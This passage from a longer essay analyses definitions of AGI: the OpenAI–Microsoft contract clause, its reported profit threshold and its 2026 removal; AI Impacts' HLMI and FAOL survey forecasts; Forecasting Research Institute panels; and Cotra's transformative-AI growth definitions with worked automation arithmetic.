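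The limit let OpenAI sell its earlier inventions while keeping AGI for its mission. But Willison observes that a contract that depends on when someone achieves AGI needs a more concrete definition than the Charter's. He describes the clause as ending Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. OpenAI therefore had a reason to conclude that a system qualified as AGI, and Microsoft had a reason to disagree. In 2023 the finance columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI handing its investors their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to work for humanity, leaving them no legal recourse.

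In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 to define AGI by profit. According to the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with the *ability* to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. The evidence for this is indirect, because the agreement was not public and Willison quotes TechCrunch's summary of the report, which was based on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors.

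The number looks more like a financial term than a measure of intelligence. It is the sum of what the early investors could earn under their agreements, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone calculated it from what a human-level machine could do. Its likely purpose, inferred from the reported wording, was to ensure that Microsoft kept its rights until it could expect its full return.

A profit threshold had an advantage for the two companies because accountants can check profits without having to agree about intelligence, autonomy or what "most" means. But profit also depends on prices, competition and costs, which are not properties of the AI system.

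How long a company takes to earn $100 billion in profit from the same AI system depends on prices and costs. Suppose it sells 10 billion units of office work a year at $10 each and spends $6 a unit on computing power and everything else. It makes $40 billion a year and reaches $100 billion in two and a half years. If a rival with an equally good system forces the price down to $7, the first company makes $10 billion a year and needs ten years. If the price falls to $6, it makes no profit and never reaches $100 billion. At a price of $7, cheaper chips that cut the cost from $6 to $5 would double the profit and shorten the time from ten years to five.

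The threshold can therefore be wrong in both directions. An oil company can make $100 billion in profit without any intelligent machines, and an AI company might do so with a popular but limited product. OpenAI expected something like this, since its Charter predicts that AI will have a broad impact on society before AGI. A company could also build AGI and give most of the benefit away. Brockman and Sutskever's own example of a good outcome was a network of AI doctors available to everyone at very low cost, which could save many lives without ever meeting the profit threshold.

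The word "ability" also weakens the main advantage of using profit. Accountants can verify what a company has earned, but not what its systems could earn. If the contract required actual profits, the definition might not have been met until years after OpenAI built a capable system. If it required only the ability to make them, someone had to forecast prices, costs and competition, and OpenAI and Microsoft would have had strong reasons to produce different forecasts. Nilsson had used much the same qualification so that slow adoption would not affect his test. That works for jobs, because an examiner can give a machine the work and see whether it can do it, but nobody can test in advance whether a system will make $100 billion.

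### The expert panel and the end of the AGI clause

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would still declare AGI itself, but that an independent expert panel would now verify the declaration. Until AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first.

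A panel could examine what a system does, which a profit figure cannot show, and OpenAI could no longer settle the matter by declaring AGI when it suited the company. But by the published description, the panel was only to verify declarations, so it had no role if OpenAI built AGI and did not declare it.

The panel would also have needed criteria, which the announcement did not supply. Experts are no better than anyone else at deciding whether "most" refers to tasks or wages, because that is a choice, not a question of fact. A panel of Agüera y Arcas, Chollet and Marcus, who each look for something different in AGI, might never reach a verdict.

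On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. Their public statements do not establish whether that definition was still the reported profit threshold or the Charter's wording. The panel would mainly have needed accountants and market analysts to apply the profit threshold, but people who could test AI systems on a very wide range of work to apply the Charter's wording.

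The question stopped mattering two months later, on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which it would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes that under the earlier terms, these payments would have ended on a finding that OpenAI had reached AGI. The percentage stayed the same, but the total was now capped. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and would no longer be exclusive, and Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

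OpenAI's announcement did not mention AGI. Willison and the technology site The Verge both inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was no longer in force. Brockman later supported that reading at the Astra briefing, where he said that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, according to a report by The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

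Dates, percentages and caps are much easier to enforce than a definition of AGI. Both companies now know how long the payments and the licence will last, whatever OpenAI builds. But they gave up the clause's original purpose, which was to keep AGI outside the commercial licence. As far as the published terms show, if OpenAI built an undisputed AGI in 2029, Microsoft could use it for three years.

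The definition does not seem to have worked well in the contract. Two well-advised companies spent almost seven years with an agreement that depended on AGI. They tried a profit figure, if the press report is right, then a panel, and finally chose terms that apply whether or not anyone builds AGI. This is only one case, though, and the companies may have had other reasons for changing the contract, such as OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud companies.

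### Whether OpenAI claims to have met the definition

OpenAI released Astra just over four months after amending the agreement. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman said at the briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

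OpenAI does not claim in the launch post that Astra meets the Charter's definition either, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* found no such formal claim in the launch materials.

Brockman seems to have used a looser standard. In the Stratechery interview, before the launch, he called AGI "blurry" and said that OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise. He thought that the previous model, Astra itself or the next one would cross most people's AGI threshold. This standard depends on public opinion, which a survey could measure, but it has little to do with the Charter.

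OpenAI's published results do not establish that Astra meets the Charter's definition. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with several steps. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1% on AutomationBench. Benchmark designers choose how hard to make their tasks, so failing more than half of AutomationBench does not show that Astra would fail at more than half of ordinary work. Judging whether Astra outperforms humans would require human scores on the same tasks, but OpenAI's tables compare it only with other AI models.

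Tech Trenches complains that the launch materials also left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks. It concedes that a high score would not have proved AGI and that leaving the test out does not disprove it. It also argues that people could check the Charter's definition because it "pointed at payroll". This overstates what payroll data can show, because they reflect adoption as well as capability.

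The experts who reject the claim that Astra is AGI mostly use other definitions. Toby Walsh, who promised to eat his hat if Astra had no trivial failings, doubted that it matched *all* human cognitive abilities. Astra could have such failings and still meet the Charter's definition, since a system might fail at things an eight-year-old can do and still outperform people at most paid work. Walsh also told Information Age that there would probably never be a single test for AGI. Johnson did not think Astra had achieved AGI on the public evidence, because no definition was stable enough to judge by. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose puzzles gave Astra its most famous score, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

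Altman has stopped defending the term AGI, which he called an "irrelevant marketing term" shortly before the launch. He said that declaring AGI would have no significance, although he also thought it was "sort of" here, or at least close. Walsh agreed about the marketing but said that OpenAI needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Altman's position is easier to hold now that the clause has ended. Before April 2026, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI could have gone to a panel and changed what Microsoft was entitled to. By September, Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without affecting those payments. That sequence does not show that OpenAI changed the contract so that it could make the claim.

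In an essay of 30 November 2026, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI proposed that AI developers be required to show sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. They named perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for these thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. A developer can calculate it before selling anything, and it does not depend on prices or customers, but it does not directly show whether the model can do anyone's job.

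### Unpaid care and the choice of what to count

In *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that definitions of AGI can present choices about values as if they were technical. By choosing "economically valuable work", OpenAI decided which human activities count toward general intelligence, but the definition reads like an engineering specification. Better wording could settle many of the disputes about the Charter, but it would not remove this objection alone.

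Johnson also mentioned unpaid care, which a definition based on paid work leaves out. If two neighbours start paying each other for childcare that each used to do at home, the amount of paid work goes up but the skills required stay the same, so such a definition must be measuring something besides intelligence.

One possible answer is that the Charter does not say "paid". Unpaid care has economic value too, and economists can estimate it from the hours people spend on it and what a paid carer would charge. A reader could therefore include unpaid care, and "most economically valuable work" would then cover much more of what people do. But carers' wages are low in many countries, partly for reasons that have little to do with how hard or important the work is, so using those wages brings back the same value judgement.

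The best reply is that a definition only has to suit its purpose. Someone who wants to know when AI could threaten people's incomes should look at paid work, because most people get their income from it. Unemployment statistics also leave out unpaid parenting, and neither omission implies that parenting is worthless or easy. Brockman also said in the Stratechery interview that people are valuable because they are human, and not just because they can do tasks. Every definition of AGI has to leave something out, and the people who write one can explain what they chose and why.

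This reply works well for a contract or a labour forecast, which has a limited purpose that can be stated. It works less well for the Charter, where OpenAI uses the definition to describe what it is trying to build for the benefit of all humanity. A company with that aim has to decide which abilities to work on first, and a definition based on economic value favours the ones that customers will pay for.

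## Grace's definitions and what surveyed experts forecast

Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project that has been asking AI researchers since 2016 when machines will surpass people. She needed a definition of human-level AI that respondents could apply in a few minutes. They could not negotiate the wording the way OpenAI and Microsoft did, so she settled several points that OpenAI left open in its Charter.

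Grace defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labor (FAOL) as the point at which the same is true of every occupation. For both, she tells respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

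### What the conditions rule out

"Unaided" excludes people and machines working together, so software that only makes a bookkeeper faster is not evidence of HLMI, and neither is a machine whose entries someone has to check. But Grace writes "machines" in the plural, so a large collection of narrow programs could qualify, as it could under Nilsson's wording.

"Better and more cheaply" rules out work that is only acceptable, which would satisfy Nilsson's test, and adds a cost condition that the Charter lacks. This wording is clear, but it makes HLMI depend partly on wages. Suppose a robot packs boxes better than any person and costs $25 an hour to run. Packing is automatable where packers cost $30 an hour but not where they cost $20, even though the robot is the same. The definition does not specify whose wages to use.

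Because FAOL covers every occupation, a single occupation that is hard to automate would be enough to delay it, even one that employs only a few hundred people.

The instruction about feasibility has the same effect as Nilsson's qualification that a job counts once machines could do it. FAOL requires only that somebody could build the machines. Grace was more precise about the narrower tasks in her surveys, which count as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do them in less than a year if it chose to. She set no such time limit for HLMI or FAOL.

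In the jury example of the last exclusion, courts want human jurors however well a machine weighs evidence, so respondents should ignore that preference. Grace excludes only aspects of a job, not whole jobs. A marriage counsellor's job still counts, minus whatever clients value only because it comes from a person, and respondents have to decide for themselves how much of the job that leaves.

### Four surveys since 2016

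The best-known of Grace's surveys ran from 5 to 24 October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. To keep the survey short, Grace and her colleagues gave many of the questions to only a random subset of participants, and 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 the one about FAOL.

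Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The headline year is when the average probability reaches 50%.

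That year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. A fourth survey took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, the fourth survey's forecasts were earlier, at 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Gap in years |
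|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The HLMI forecast changed most between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues, but this probably does not explain the change, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the added venues held similar opinions to the rest.

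It is harder to say what the researchers learned in that year. Both surveys included the same 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and transcribing speech. The forecasts for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later, while HLMI moved 13 years earlier and FAOL 48. Between 2016 and 2023, forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey moved later, even though HLMI moved 14 years earlier. If respondents based their forecasts for "every task" on their forecasts for particular tasks, the two should move roughly together. The general forecasts may instead reflect a broader sense of how fast AI is progressing.

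The researchers also disagree widely, which the averages don't show. The 2023 estimate has a narrower margin of error than the 2022 one, but Grace and her colleagues attribute this to the larger sample, not to closer agreement. In the first three surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America.

### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

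Respondents should have given nearly the same answer to both questions. If keeping a firm's books is a task, machines that can do every task can do the bookkeeper's job, and FAOL cannot come after HLMI. If the job is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do all of them should at least be close to doing the job. Yet the 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of FAOL only by 2037, and their 50% date for FAOL was 69 years later than their 50% date for HLMI. Grace and her colleagues call this gap surprising and write that they do not know why it exists. According to Portfolio, the reason was still unclear after the 2024 survey.

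Chance differences between the two groups are unlikely to be the cause, because the groups were large and randomly assigned, and the forecast date for FAOL has been more than half a century later in all four surveys.

Forecasts depend heavily on how the question about dates is asked, though this should matter little. In 2023, respondents who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Both headline figures include answers to both forms of the question, so the difference in form cannot be the main cause of the gap between them.

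The curve fitting may have widened the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Respondents who gave probabilities for dates up to 50 years ahead gave no forecast beyond 2073. The HLMI year falls within that range, but the FAOL year is 43 years beyond it, so for these respondents it depends on the shape of the fitted curve. A gamma distribution also eventually approaches 100%, so the method cannot represent a belief that machines will never do every job.

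Another possible explanation is the order of the questions. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to say when machines could fully take over from truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen. This presumably made them think about hard cases, which a question about *all* occupations requires. Suppose each of the 831 occupations in the US employment projections had a 99.9% chance of being automatable by some date, and that these chances were independent. The chance that all of them were automatable by then would be about 44% (0.999⁸³¹ ≈ 0.44). The chances are not actually independent, because one breakthrough could help automate hundreds of occupations, but people who do not look for the hardest case will still tend to name too early a date.

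The same reasoning applies to every task, so on this explanation the HLMI dates are too early because nobody prompted those respondents to think of the hardest task. The survey provides some support for this, because respondents expected HLMI *before* they expected a machine to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics. The two forecasts are consistent only if these problems are beyond human workers too, which is possible. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so somebody could check whether people who happened to get harder tasks also gave later dates for HLMI.

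However, hard final cases cannot be the whole explanation. The combined forecasts for surgeons and for AI researchers, each a single occupation, were already later than the forecast for HLMI. Much of the gap therefore appeared before respondents were asked about all occupations.

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so somebody who feared a war or a collapse might give a later date for FAOL. But the fear would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. Suppose researchers thought that FAOL had an 80% chance of arriving by 2116 if science continued undisturbed. To lower that to 50%, they would need to see a 37.5% chance of a disruption that stopped it for generations, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The covid pandemic, by comparison, did not delay AI by even a decade. Respondents who were asked about FAOL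 also never saw the HLMI question, so it is doubtful that many noticed the missing clause.

Some respondents may have considered adoption even though the question told them not to. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a world in which nobody has a job, and a researcher who pictured that world would add time for delays caused by unions, regulators and cautious employers. "High-level machine intelligence" sounds like a property of machines, so it seems less likely to bring those delays to mind. This explanation seems plausible, but the survey data can't show how many respondents made this mistake.

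The remaining explanations depend on what respondents took a task to be. One is that they took "task" to mean mental work and "occupation" to include manual work, so they thought FAOL would have to wait for robots. But the survey's list of tasks included folding laundry, installing the wiring in a house and running a five-kilometre race on two legs. The forecast for AI researchers also counts against this explanation, because their work is mostly done at a computer and respondents still expected machines to replace them after HLMI.

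An explanation that fits the evidence better, though still a guess, is that people think of a task as short and clearly specified, and of an occupation as including all the work that nobody writes down. Fine-tuning a language model is a task, but an AI researcher also has to decide which question is worth a year's work, notice when a result looks wrong and persuade colleagues to drop a favourite project. Respondents do this job themselves, and they expected a machine to reproduce a published machine-learning paper long before one could replace the person who wrote it. A direct test would be to ask the same people both questions and have anyone whose answers differed explain why.

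### What the gap means for forecasts about jobs

Someone aged 25 at the time of the 2023 survey would be 49 in the HLMI year and 118 in the FAOL year. A newspaper could report either year as the date when researchers expect AGI, and a reader would plan a career very differently depending on which one it reported.

FAOL looks like the closer match to a definition based on jobs, since Nilsson and Grace both count occupations. But FAOL requires more than a full score on Nilsson's test, and it is even further from the Charter, where "most" would be enough. If the last few occupations account for much of the delay, machines might do 60% of all paid work decades before FAOL. Grace did not ask when that would happen, so neither of her dates is a forecast of AGI as OpenAI defines it.

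The FAOL date is also unstable. For the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gave a median answer of 100 years for a 50% chance of FAOL, or 2116, while Grace's later method of averaging curves gives 2136. When opinion is divided into camps, a few changed answers can move this kind of average a lot. If 52 of 100 researchers are sure that FAOL will come by 2050 and the other 48 are sure that it will not come before 2150, the 50% year is no later than 2050. If three people move from the first camp to the second, it jumps to 2150 or later. Real answers are more evenly spread, so the jumps are smaller, but the FAOL year still moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier over the next year.

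Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and advised against quoting a single median year. He pooled the answers about tasks and occupations and found a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range gives a much fairer picture of what these researchers believe than a single date does. Pooling assumes that respondents asked about tasks and those asked about occupations were forecasting the same event. If the two terms meant different things to them, the pooled range mixes two forecasts.

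### A panel with a narrower definition

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a regular panel on AI. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. The institute asked them about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

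This definition excludes physical jobs such as roofing and dishwashing, so robots' poor dexterity cannot delay the date when it is met. It also specifies which humans the machine must outperform, which OpenAI's definition does not, and the word "every" keeps it strict.

Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert put it at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. The experts' median probability that it would arrive before 2100 was 80%. Multiplying this by the 50% chance that the experts' median date alone suggests gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. This is an approximation, because the expert with the median date may not be the one with the median probability.

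These dates are much closer to Grace's HLMI than to her FAOL, even though the definition refers to occupations. However, this comparison cannot settle whether physical work explains the gap between HLMI and FAOL in her surveys. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100 rules out the later answers that push FAOL into the next century, and the panel includes many people who are not AI researchers.

The institute asked for the chance that most panellists will agree that AGI exists by 2100, which is not quite the same as the chance that it will exist. It used a similar method for a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario as the best description of 2030. The institute first presented this figure as a 23% chance of rapid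 progress, but corrected its report after critics objected. The two figures can be very different, because a forecaster who is certain that AI will just miss the scenario might still expect a quarter of the panel to choose it.

### From capability to growth

We can't infer what someone expects to happen to the economy from their date for AGI, and we can infer little about the AI capabilities they expect from their forecast of economic growth. For example, two economists might both expect growth of 2% a year without rapid progress in AI. One thinks rapid progress is 80% likely and would raise growth to 3%. The other thinks it is only 10% likely but would raise growth to 10%. Both expect average growth of 2.8% (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 for the first, and 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 for the second).

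To separate these beliefs, a survey has to ask people to assume that AI has the capability. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists, AI experts and forecasters to assume rapid AI progress and forecast GDP growth and labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

Someone who accepts rapid progress and still predicts modest growth must expect slow adoption or bottlenecks, which are parts of production that AI does not speed up. The forecast of labor force participation adds information about jobs. High growth with steady participation would mean that AI makes workers more productive or that displaced workers find something else to do. If participation falls sharply, machines may have replaced people who then gave up looking for work, or people may have become rich enough to stop working. To distinguish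 between these two outcomes, a forecaster would also have to say who receives the income.

According to Portfolio, the experts on the institute's panel also expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. These are hours that people work with AI's help, so even a correct forecast would be weak evidence of how many workers a machine could replace.

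### How much the forecasts can bear

About 15% of the people invited to the 2023 survey reported in Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) responded. One reader objected that researchers who are unconcerned about AI's risks may have ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. Grace and her colleagues checked for this sort of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes bias from differences between groups less likely, but people with strong views about AI may still have been more likely to reply within each group.

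In 2024, invitations went to 19,874 addresses and the response rate was 10%. Portfolio also reports that leading AI companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names, so the survey probably under-represents the people who build the most capable systems. They may know more than other researchers about what is coming, though they also have more reason to be enthusiastic about it.

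In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods, Grace points out that four versions of a 2023 question about the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad produced similar medians, 5% in three cases and 10% in the other. This consistency is some evidence that the researchers hold a stable view of the risk, though it doesn't show that 5% is accurate. But their forecasts of when machines will do all human work change with the wording of the question.

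Knowing a lot about AI also doesn't make someone good at predicting it. Grace and her colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting. To forecast FAOL, respondents would also need to know what hundreds of other occupations involve, and machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of a roofer's work, for example.

Short-range forecasts are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how well the best AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. Experts may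 also be underestimating how soon AI will be able to do programmers' jobs. But if respondents were right to expect a long delay between AI doing the tasks and doing the job, their forecast for the occupation could still be about right.

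## Cotra's transformative AI and definitions by economic growth

Nilsson, OpenAI and Grace all compare what machines can do with what human workers can do. Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, focused on AI's consequences instead. In 2016 he introduced the term transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, contrasts this term with AGI, which describes the technology itself.

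Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, told Daniel Filan in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) why her colleagues used the term "transformative AI". They wanted to discuss what could make AI extremely good or bad without first settling whether it would be one program or many, or whether it could love. She admitted that the definition was not very concrete.

### A tenfold rise in growth

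Cotra (2020) put a number on Karnofsky's comparison in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* quotes her definition of transformative AI as "software which causes a tenfold acceleration in the rate of ...". She also assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable.

The factor of ten comes from the rise in world output growth from roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 to 1% a year after 1850. The same acceleration today would take growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%, and the world economy would more than double in four years. But the factor depends on an early growth rate that historians can only estimate. If the true rate before 1700 was 0.05%, the Industrial Revolution was a twentyfold acceleration, and the same reasoning would require growth of 40–60%. "Tenfold" is therefore best treated as a conventional way of saying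 "enormous".

Like Nilsson's qualification, the assumption about profitable use keeps slow adoption from affecting whether AI meets the definition. If governments banned the software, it would still be transformative by Cotra's definition, although Karnofsky's transition would never happen. But nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown if every firm had bought all the AI it could profitably use.

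Even if growth reached 20%, someone would still have to show that software caused it. *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* applies Cotra's threshold to David Roodman's statistical model of past world output. On the median path, output doubles between 2037 and 2040, which would date transformative AI to around 2037. The model produces this date by extending the long historical acceleration of growth and uses no information about AI.

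### The virtual professional

To forecast a date, Cotra needed a more technical definition than a growth rate. She told Filan to imagine that developers trained a "virtual human" today, a virtual professional that could do the range of things a human worker can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She thought this would be sufficient for transformative AI but not quite necessary, since superhuman ability at some things might make up for a model's gaps in others.

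She then estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a model. Her central estimate for the human brain was the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. She guessed that a transformative model would need about ten times as many, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. In three of her six methods, she used trends in machine learning to estimate that training would take very roughly 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations in total. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had taken about 10²³. She estimated that transformative AI would arrive in the year when somebody could first afford the training.

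Her forecast is therefore about affordable computing power. A conclusion about growth also requires two assumptions: that enough computing power would produce the virtual professional, and that the virtual professional would then transform the economy. Cotra acknowledged the uncertainty in the first assumption. She said that several specialised models might together have the same effect sooner, and that a shortage of training data might delay it. Her model's estimates of the computing power needed spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

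Such a rough forecast could still help Open Philanthropy, which mainly wanted to know whether there was a serious chance of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years. If so, it would spend more on AI risk and could aim its grants at existing institutions and methods.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the report's main forecast, centred on the 2050s, no longer seems plausible, and Cotra had moved her own forecast to 2040 by 2022. But the post treats the report's forecast as a date for AGI, which is not the same as a date for tenfold growth.

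Karnofsky also moved toward a more specific capability, which he calls PASTA. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he focuses on AI systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA is narrower than the virtual professional in that a system could have it without being able to sell insurance, but broader in that it includes scientific work done at a laboratory bench.

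### Lower thresholds

Economists and executives have proposed less extreme figures. In their draft, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal mention growth of 30% a year as one possible marker of transformative AI, but they doubt that any single indicator has a sharp boundary. They also see a problem with using the share of human tasks that AI can do, since machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800. Such a measure needs a list of tasks fixed at a particular date, like Nilsson's list of jobs.

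The 2025 version of the three economists' agenda sets the threshold at a sustained rise in TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average. This is much lower than Cotra's threshold, even after allowing for the extra investment that higher productivity brings. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models a US economy in which TFP grows by 1% a year without AI. Once capital has adjusted, GDP growth is TFP growth divided by labour's 60% share of income, plus 0.33 percentage points for the growing workforce, which comes to 2%. By the same arithmetic, TFP growth of 3–5% would give GDP growth of about 5–9%.

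Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2025 that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%, and dismissed companies' own claims to have reached AGI. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI still contained the AGI clause at the time, so he had a commercial reason to prefer a demanding test. At 10% a year, the world economy would double in a little over seven years.

The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that offered prizes for arguments about AI in 2022, asked readers to imagine a world in which cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour. It counted as AGI any AI that transformed the real world as profoundly as those systems would, and avoided naming a growth rate. To apply this definition, a reader first has to work out how much such systems would change an economy.

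### From automated work to output

The simplest way to connect jobs to growth is to imagine an economy with 100 tasks and 100 workers, one for each task. All the tasks take the same amount of labour, and every product needs them in fixed proportions. Machines then take over 50 of the tasks at no cost and in any quantity. If the 50 displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has two workers, and the economy can produce twice as much of everything. When machines take over a fraction *f* of the tasks,

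new output = old output × 1 / (1 − *f*)

At 90% automation, ten workers share each remaining task and output rises tenfold. If the change is spread over ten years, automating half the tasks adds about 7% a year to growth, and automating 90% adds about 26%. On these assumptions, a machine that barely met OpenAI's standard of "most" economically valuable work would miss Nadella's benchmark unless ordinary growth made up the difference, while one that could do 90% of the tasks would be within Cotra's range.

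Equal steps on Nilsson's scale can raise output by different amounts. Automating the first 10% of tasks raises output by 11%, and so does going from 90% to 91%. Growth also depends on how fast tasks are automated. If machines took over half the tasks in two and a half years, annual growth would rise by about 32 percentage points. If the same machines took over the same tasks in 30 years, it would rise by just over 2 points. This source of growth would stop once the machines had taken over every task they could do.

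Nobody is unemployed at the end of this process, even with 90% of the tasks automated, because the workers have all moved to the remaining tasks. You could not detect the automation from the number of people in work alone.

The multipliers depend heavily on the assumptions. Each row after the first in the table below changes one assumption. The growth rates are again calculated by spreading the gain over ten years.

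| Assumption | 50% of tasks automated | 90% of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Free machines, fixed proportions, all workers move | 2.0 times (7% a year) | 10 times (26%) |
| A machine costs a fifth as much as a worker | 1.7 times (5%) | 3.6 times (14%) |
| Only half of the displaced workers move | 1.5 times (4%) | 5.5 times (19%) |
| Production also needs buildings and equipment, which stay fixed | 1.5 times (4%) | 4.0 times (15%) |
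| Producers can partly replace scarce tasks with cheap ones | 4.0 times (15%) | 100 times (58%) |

The cost of machines matters most when they do nearly everything. If a machine costs a fifth as much as a worker, even complete automation can multiply output by at most five. If none of the displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks, output would not rise at all, because those tasks would have the same number of workers as before. The row for buildings and equipment assumes that labour receives 60% of income, as Korinek and colleagues do. It also assumes that firms add nothing to their capital for ten years, which is too pessimistic.

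The last row shows the opposite effect. It uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, as in Korinek and colleagues' model. At that value, when one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, producers use about 0.5% more of it relative to the other. Free machine work can then make up for some of the scarce human work. The multiplier at 90% is 100 if the machines are free, but about 4 if they cost a fifth as much as workers.

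In all these cases, *f* should be a share of labour, not a count of tasks. In the accounts office where 90% of the tasks took up only 10% of the hours, automating those tasks would raise output by 11%, not tenfold.

The calculation suggests that virtual professionals may not bring growth of 20–30% a year just by taking over today's remote work. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates that about 34% of the tasks in US occupations can be done remotely, based on classifications by the language model GPT-4o. If those tasks also make up 34% of labour, and all tasks are needed in fixed proportions, automating them would multiply output by about 1.5. Spread over ten years, that is growth of 4% a year. With the easier substitution in the table's last row, it would be nearly 9%. To sustain 20–30% a year for long, virtual professionals would also have to invent robots or otherwise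 speed up technology, which is the capability Karnofsky came to focus on.

### Why the remaining human work matters so much

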